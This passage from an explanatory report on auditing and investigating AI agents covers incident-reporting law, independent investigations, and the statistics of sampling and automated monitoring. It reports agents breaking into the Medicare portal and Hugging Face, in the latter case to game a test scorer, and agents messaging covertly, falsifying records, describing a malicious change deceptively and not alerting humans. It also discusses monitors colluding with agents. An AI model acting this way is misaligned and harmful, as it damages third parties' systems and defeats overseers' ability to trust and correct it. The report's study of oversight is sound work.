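| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
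| 11 September | The agency's security team finds the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |

According to OpenAI's e-mail, the agent could run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The breach was therefore both a low-harm incident and a near miss, because an agent with the same access to a server full of patient records could have done far more damage.

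#### What the four duties would have required

Article 73 would have required nothing of OpenAI, because the company was using the agent internally for research, not selling a high-risk system in the EU, and the breach took place in Australia.

The Code is the most likely of the four to apply. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI has described how its safety work fits the Code. If this was a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI first knew of its model's involvement on 12 August, the report was due by 17 August. But an official could reasonably say that reading file names and aggregate statistics was not serious. It is also uncertain how far the duty to report extends to a breach that an internal model commits outside the EU.

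California's law applies to OpenAI, but the breach killed or injured nobody, and no published evidence suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. If the breach had qualified, the deadline for reporting it would have been 27 August. Under New York's law, which was not yet in force, the 72-hour deadline would have been 15 August, but the breach probably would not have triggered that law either. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) identifies a more general problem for US lawmakers, which is that serious incidents in testing and training may pose no imminent risk of catastrophe.

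Even if all four duties had applied, OpenAI would have reported only to offices in Europe, California and New York. None of the four requires a developer to notify the owner of a computer its agent has broken into. Services Australia needed the information most, because it could repair the portal and search its own logs for other intruders.

All four deadlines also start only when the company learns of the incident or has reason to suspect it. OpenAI could therefore have spent the first 54 days unaware of the breach without missing any of them. It found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Anthropic's delay was longer. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, one of its models accessed outside systems during a test in January, and Anthropic missed this in its first review of 141,006 test sessions.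 It found the incident in a later review and disclosed it on 9 September. A duty to search logs for unauthorised access within, say, a week might have helped in both cases, whereas a shorter reporting deadline would not have.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). OpenAI had e-mailed an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Albanese's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the e-mail. A reporting law would therefore also need to name a contact at the company and one in the government. Information Age reports that the case has strengthened the government's plans for AI safety legislation in 2027.

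### Investigating the cause

The published parts of OpenAI's e-mail explain how the agent entered the server, but not why it ignored a refusal. On 28 July, METR proposed that independent researchers investigate such questions after serious incidents, or at least review the company's investigation in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal.

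One part of the investigation would establish what happened: which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people and whether copies of the model colluded. Investigators would also ask whether the agent would have gone further under other conditions. The other part would look for the cause in training and check whether the developer's planned remedy addresses it.

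In the Medicare case, investigators might suspect that OpenAI had rewarded agents for finding an answer even when a website refused access. To test this, they could proceed as follows:

1. They run the same model in similar situations, for example on 100 simulated portals that refuse a request, and count how often it breaks in.
2. They use another language model to search the training records for attempts in which the agent got around a refusal, and check what reward those attempts received.
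3. The developer trains a second version without the suspicious tasks, and the investigators repeat the first test.

METR calls the third step an ablation. If the original model broke into 30 of the 100 portals and the new version broke into 6, the removed tasks probably caused most of the behaviour. The result could still mislead if the behaviour had more than one cause. In the simplified GPT-4o example, flattery scored higher only when both new reward signals were present. Removing either would have stopped it, so an investigator who tested only one would have blamed that signal alone.

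These tests require far more than a log. METR asks for access to the models, complete transcripts or the original test environments, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower ones so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

#### METR's 44 incidents

METR has also collected 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades each for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent exceeded its task. The agents showed elements of both in 25 incidents. In 5, they took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

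The collection cannot show how common such behaviour is. METR took 18 incidents from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Companies shared 2 anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from OpenAI. Anthropic's models dominate this group at least partly because Anthropic published more. Another weakness is that METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to rank incidents within each level of severity, and 7 of the incidents involved that model.

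None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the collection. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld more severe incidents. In October it warned that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour, and it now wants developers to protect their observability tools as security-critical infrastructure.

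### Who can send in auditors

An incident report contains what the company knows and chooses to write. An auditor can look for what the report leaves out, but needs a right of access, which a government or the company can grant.

The EU has the strongest public powers so far. Its AI Office can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, and it sent its first formal requests on 29 August. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The AI Act also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. The amending law clarifies the AI Office's powers to inspect companies on site for systems it supervises directly.

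Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. These work well for checking whether a developer follows its own procedures, but an incident may need investigating long before the next audit. California has chosen a registry of auditors, which could exclude those with financial ties to the developers they examine, but being listed does not by itself give an auditor access to a company's logs.

The Associated Press reported that the signatories of the White House accord of 29 September, who include the heads of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would not be breaking the law.

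The companies' separate pledges to host evaluators have already led to some access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. At OpenAI, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research and three other assessors followed in November.

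#### Cost

A 50,000-euro investigation isn't worthwhile for a single overcharge of 550 euros, but it could be for 10,000 of them. Regulators could therefore collect small complaints and investigate only when a pattern appears. Audits are also a greater burden on small companies. A fixed cost of 200,000 euros is a tenth of the revenue of a company that earns 2 million, but negligible for a large developer. This is a good reason to start with the largest developers, but doing so leaves out companies like the one that runs Room.

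Skilled auditors are also scarce. METR reported in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, which should pay for more staff. It now tests models, reviews risk reports, investigates incidents and, according to The Decoder, gives technical support to the EU's AI Office. If METR's methods missed a type of misbehaviour, companies and regulators might both miss it.

#### Independence

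A company that invites an auditor can also decide what the auditor examines. After OpenAI limited METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation in this way. Fortune concludes that a regulator should be able to investigate and to compel companies to hand over evidence.

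Better contracts can remove part of the problem. Anthropic has agreed to let METR publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. For METR's investigation of Anthropic's four security incidents, the company also offered transcripts from outside the incident period and allowed employees to share confidential information. But the first agreement ran for only eight weeks, and extending it required both sides' consent. An auditor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody edits the report.

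#### Confidentiality

Auditors who can search training data and run unreleased models hold information that competitors and criminals would like to steal. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its infrastructure and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR considered both attacks to be near misses and spent more on security.

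Developers can reduce this risk by letting auditors work on company hardware, as Anthropic does, so that the data never leaves the company's systems. But the developer could then see which files the auditors open and might guess what they are about to find. Anthropic is also allowed to redact customer data, legally privileged information and some details of its models' architecture. Readers don't need customers' names, but they might need the architectural details to judge a finding about hidden reasoning.

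## What audits of deployed agents can establish

Audits of deployed agents are better at confirming harm than at ruling it out. A single unapproved booking proves a violation, but when an audit finds no violations, the auditor may have looked in the wrong place. Even so, the auditor can often calculate how much that result rules out.

### The Hugging Face investigation

One of the most detailed public examples is the investigation of OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit a given weakness in a program. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

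Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they learned from six days at OpenAI over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. The analysis required about $400,000 worth of model use, which OpenAI provided for free, but OpenAI did not otherwise pay for the work.

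The transcripts showed the agents' reasoning, which a record of network traffic would not have captured. According to that reasoning, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for another way to get a passing score. Their reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was outside their assignment. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did.

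The investigation covered dates set by OpenAI and seven questions agreed by the two sides. It left out other important questions, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned remedies would work. OpenAI had also deactivated the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, so the investigators could not run it again under different conditions to see what had triggered the behaviour. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the published report, and readers cannot check the paraphrases that make up the rest.

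### Gaps in the records

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript that each one came from. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators found the transcripts for only three of these. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. After a larger check, OpenAI estimated that the set contained about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

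OpenAI then used a simpler rule and supplied transcripts of the test runs in which the message board's address appeared. There were almost 1,200, some of them already in the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and found a likely author for six more.

The same check would work for a booking service. An auditor could take 100 random hotel charges from a bank's records and search the company's logs for the agent's order behind each one. If the logs contained only 30 of the orders, the absence of violations in them would be very weak evidence that the agent had committed none.

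Even the larger set of transcripts had gaps. Some transcripts ended early, and others lost a stretch of activity when the agent's working environment was reset to an earlier state. One agent noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending messages it had written, because a reset had erased that period from both its memory and the transcript. The investigators estimate that they had slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

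OpenAI estimates that the collection contains at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned messages that agents sent through the internal software it covers. The estimate was consistent with what the investigators saw, but they did not check it carefully. Agents also communicated in places that the collection did not cover, including outside services.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for single actions. The investigators estimated these from points where the transcript showed the time, for instance because an agent had read a computer's clock, and assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced. To test the method, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was wrong by about nine hours. The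 test over-represents busy periods, in which known times are close together, so errors may be larger elsewhere.

Errors of a few seconds hardly matter in an attack that lasted for days, but in the hotel case only fourteen seconds separated the request for approval from the booking. If the times were estimated, an auditor might not be able to tell whether the approval came before the payment.

### AI analysts

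A person who reads 250 words a minute needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Even at a million tokens per transcript, 1,300 transcripts would take 65,000 hours, or nearly 40 working years. Wijk and colleagues therefore left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked selected passages themselves.

These AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators took a while to notice some of the errors. One analyst missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no human could have done the work in the time available.

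The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave the change a harmless-looking description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

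More seriously, the analysts may have misled the investigators deliberately. GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced the analysis, was also the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have detected any.

An auditor could reduce this risk by using a model from another developer, although similar training may have given the two models similar weaknesses. The auditor could also add transcripts with known violations and count how many the analyst finds. An analyst that finds 45 out of 50 probably catches about 90 per cent of violations like those. Violations that an agent tried to hide could be much harder to find.

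### From agents under test to agents in use

The share of agents that joined the attack, 700 out of 1,200, is a poor guide to how often customers' agents misbehave. OpenAI had not intended the main model for release and had switched off the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work in GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be attacked in the required way. A booking agent may also receive an impossible task, such as finding a room for 20 euros in a city that has none at that price, but it would rarely have several days and hundreds of other agents to look for a way around the problem.

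The investigators' methods carry over better than their numbers, but an auditor of deployed agents would usually have less to work with.

| | Hugging Face investigation | Audit of a booking service |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agents | OpenAI | Often several companies |
| Where to look | A known attack within a known week | Possibly no suspicion at all |
| Reasoning | Unedited, for almost all the agents involved | Available only if the deployer received and kept it |
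| Instructions | Test tasks | Requests from real users, with their private details |

OpenAI could hand over complete transcripts because they came from its own tests. A booking company would need a legal basis for showing customers' messages to an auditor. It could remove private details first, but that might also remove the text that explained the agent's choice, such as a mention of a medical condition that made a more expensive room necessary.

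The Hugging Face investigators also knew which week to examine and which words to search for. An auditor with no particular incident in mind has to decide which of millions of actions to read.

### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose an auditor picks $n$ actions at random from a booking company's logs and finds no violation. If the true rate of violations is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The auditor can reject any rate that would give the clean result a probability below 5 per cent. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies

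$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$. After 300 clean actions, the rate of violations could still be 1 per cent. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, the auditor has to review about 300,000 actions. At one minute each, this would take 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. Even then, a company whose agents had taken 10 million actions might have as many as 100 violations.

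The formula applies only if the reviewer recognises every violation. If the reviewer recognises only a share $s$, the limit rises to $3/(sn)$. In the second Magentic-UI study, participants with a checklist recognised 65 per cent of the wrong answers. A reviewer with the same success rate would need about 460,000 clean actions, instead of 300,000, to reach the same limit.

For some of their early questions, Wijk and colleagues searched only 10 to 30 transcripts. In one search, they found no agent that had taken the attack to be an intended part of its task. Even in 30 transcripts, finding none rules out only a share of such agents above about 10 per cent. The sample also has to be random. These transcripts came from the first set, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the result might not apply to agents outside that set.

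A sample of an agent's runs can easily miss rare events. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in incidents affecting real organisations, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had a 96 per cent chance of missing all six. Waiting for complaints would not have worked well either, because two of the three affected organisations had not detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

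Auditors can make better use of their time by sampling more heavily where they expect harm. If 50,000 of a company's 10 million actions are non-refundable purchases, an auditor could review all of them and count those that lacked a recorded approval. A random sample of 50,000 actions would include only about 250 such purchases. However, an auditor who reviewed only purchases would miss an agent that told hotels about its users' medical conditions while asking about rooms.

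### Automatic alarms

Software can read every action, which removes the sampling problem but creates a problem of false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions, 10 of which are harmful. A detector catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. In general, if a share $b$ of actions is harmful, the detector catches a share $s$ of them and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then the share of alarms that are real is

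$$\frac{bs}{bs+(1-b)f}.$$

When harm is rare, the result depends mostly on $f$.

| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 1 in 56,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 1 in 12 |

The detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is still very useful. A reviewer who picked actions at random would find one harmful action for every million checked, but one who checked alarms would find one for about every 1,100. Checking all the alarms at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours, which a large company could afford but a small one probably could not.

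A second detector could check the first one's alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones would remain. But two similar language models would probably make some of the same mistakes. If the second detector repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the reviewer would still have about 5,000 to check.

Exact rules produce far fewer false alarms. A program that compares the user's limit with the amount charged doesn't have to interpret anything, as long as both numbers are in the log. *AgentRx* (2026) describes a system that derives such rules from the descriptions of an agent's tools, the company's policies and the run itself. The system lists each step that breaks a rule, with the evidence, and a language model then judges which step was critical. Its developers tested it on 170 failed runs that people had analysed by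 hand. They note that analysing long runs by hand is expensive and hard to extend to agents with millions of daily users.

#### How well automatic review works

Language models can agree closely with human reviewers under favourable conditions. In *AutoRAS* (2026), four models and human annotators checked 100 runs for each of nine types of failure. The models agreed with the humans on 95 to 97 per cent of the 900 judgements. But the runs came from tests of general knowledge and mathematics, not from agents in use. An error rate of 3 to 5 per cent may be acceptable in such tests, but the same rate on 10 million harmless actions would produce 300,000 to 500,000 false alarms.

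High scores can also come from shortcuts. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that stop before finishing a task but still give a fluent answer. They found that failed runs tend to be longer, so a program that only measures length can look like a good detector. The step labelled as decisive is usually the last one, so a program can also score well by always naming the last step. Among failures whose decisive step could be confirmed by replaying the run, this method did hardly better than chance. In the hotel case, it would name step 8, the payment, although Trip had lost the price limit in step 4.

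Naagarajan and Streif also found that a model's internal states were better for detecting failures on their agent benchmark than the length or wording of a transcript. Because most alarms are false when failures are rare, they recommend using a monitor of internal states to rank runs for human review, not to replace the review. An outside auditor could use this method only with access to the model itself.

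OpenAI has published results from a much larger system, which monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief Australia, the system covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were testing the system, and none reached the highest level. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. A thousand alerts is manageable, so false alarms do not seem to be the main difficulty.

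The number of cases the monitor missed is harder to determine. If there were $K$ severe cases and the monitor had an independent chance $s$ of catching each, it would miss all of them with probability $(1-s)^K$. With $s=0.9$, it would miss both of two severe cases only 1 per cent of the time. If the agents hid their behaviour so well that $s$ was 0.01, it would miss all of nearly 300 cases 5 per cent of the time. The employees' reports can't show which value of $s$ is closer to the truth, because they cover only behaviour that a person had noticed.

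OpenAI checks each run several times with different models, including older ones, according to the author's replies to comments on *How we monitor internal coding agents*. The author agrees that it is a concern that a monitor could collude with the agent it watches. Older models may be less likely to share a new model's tendencies, but they may also understand less of what it does.

Automatic review can also fail when it looks for the wrong thing or starts too late. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed a review of stored transcripts that began only after OpenAI's disclosure, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the review looked specifically for signs that models had reached the internet from test environments.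 It still missed the January incident, and Anthropic eventually scanned roughly 481 million transcripts (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). In a passage quoted by Defense One (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

Auditors have few agreed methods for analysing agents' logs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) notes that much of the knowledge about how to do this is in blog posts and internal reports. Two auditors could therefore use different prompts and definitions on the same logs and report very different rates of misbehaviour.

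### Harm spread over many users

A reviewer can read every log carefully and still miss some harms, such as the travel agent's 4 per cent overcharge. Suppose an auditor compares each booked room with the cheapest equivalent room available at the time, and the difference varies from booking to booking with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average over $n$ bookings has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{n}$ points. With one booking, the standard error is 20 points, so a 4-point overcharge cannot be distinguished from chance, but with 400 bookings it falls to 1 point and the overcharge is clear. The auditor would need to know which other rooms were available, which is another reason for logs to include complete search results.

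Auditors can run controlled experiments to find what caused the overcharge, which an average alone does not show. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) ran such an experiment on agents that answer questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Hagar gave six language models the same questions and search results, and changed only a short note about the user, of the kind that agents store as memory. Over 3,000 trials, a note that the user preferred a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media increased citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points on average, though the effect varied considerably between models.

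Each of these answers might have looked reasonable to someone who read its log. Hagar could detect the effect only by comparing many answers that differed in one respect. An auditor could test a booking agent the same way by sending 1,000 identical requests with a fixed list of rooms and adding "often flies business class" to the agent's memory for half of them. If the agent chose more expensive rooms in that half, the note would be the likely cause.

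Hagar ran the models inside open-source software that researchers can inspect and change. Commercial products rarely give outsiders this much control, and a real booking agent might use its memory differently. An auditor without the company's cooperation could create test accounts with different histories, but could not hold the search results constant or see exactly what the model received.

Detecting harm that extends across several companies can require combining their records. Suppose the hiring agent at each of 100 employers considers ten applicants from each of two groups and hires three from one and two from the other. The difference of one person at each employer could easily be chance, but the combined difference, 300 hires against 200 from 1,000 applicants in each group, is very unlikely to be. Chan and colleagues suggest giving investigators no more detail than they need, starting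 with totals, then records without names, and then identifiable records if there is a compelling reason. Totals would be enough to detect the difference in hiring, but investigators would need individual applications to find out why it arose.

### Agents from different companies

Agents can also cause harm together while each follows its own company's rules. Suppose a hotel's pricing agent raises prices by 5 per cent whenever many travellers reserve rooms. Several travel companies' agents reserve rooms early whenever prices rise, to protect their customers from further increases. Each increase leads to more reservations, which lead to another increase. After ten rounds, a 100-euro room costs 163 euros. The hotel's log contains a normal response to demand, and the travel companies' logs contain sensible early reservations. An auditor would have to combine the logs in time order to see the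 loop, and even then might find that nobody had broken a rule.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, the Australian report, concludes that failures between agents can be beyond any single organisation's controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority.

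These settings also largely determine what an auditor can obtain. OpenAI controlled all the agents in the Hugging Face attack, so the investigators could request almost all the transcripts from one company. A travel marketplace with several members could require them to use a common trace identifier, record accurate times and open their logs to the same auditor after an incident. On the open internet, an auditor would have to ask each company separately, and a single refusal might leave the record of the loop incomplete. The companies may have good reasons to refuse, since a combined log would reveal their pricing strategies to anyone who could read it.

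### Agents on private hardware

People who run agents without a deployer may keep no log, or only one they can change. If such an agent attacks a service, the auditor has to start from the service's records and may never find out what instructions the agent received.

Chan and colleagues propose that compute providers help to oversee large deployments. Thousands of agents use a noticeable amount of computing power, which most businesses find cheaper to rent than to supply by buying machines. A provider that recognised a large deployment could ask the customer to prove that it used measures such as identifiers and logs. This would put some pressure on a company that ran 10,000 review-writing agents on rented machines, but would not affect someone who ran one agent on a laptop.

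The main difficulty is that a provider cannot tell from heavy use of computing power what the customer is doing. A customer who rents a thousand processors may be running agents, training a medical model or rendering a film. The provider could inspect network traffic or the programs themselves to find out, but it might then learn business secrets or details about the customer's own users. Customers who run their agents in trusted execution environments would have to give up that protection before the provider could read the agents' activity.

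Chan and colleagues point out that a handful of compute providers dominate the market, so monitoring all their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Governments could misuse the information, and criminals could steal it from a provider with poor security. False alarms would do further harm. If 20 of a provider's 200,000 business customers ran large numbers of harmful agents, a detector that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would flag 18 harmful customers and about 2,000 innocent ones. If the provider inspected a customer's data after each alarm, more than 99 per cent of the inspections would intrude on innocent companies.

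This is a strong argument against routine inspection of what customers run, but a much weaker one against asking the largest customers whether they run agents and keep logs, since the provider already knows who they are and how much computing power they rent. A dishonest customer could lie, but a false statement would give a court a specific claim to examine after an incident. The provider could also keep basic records of who rented which machines and when, and disclose them only under a court order. If a service traced thousands of false reviews to rented machines, investigators could then identify the customer without the provider having read anyone's data beforehand.
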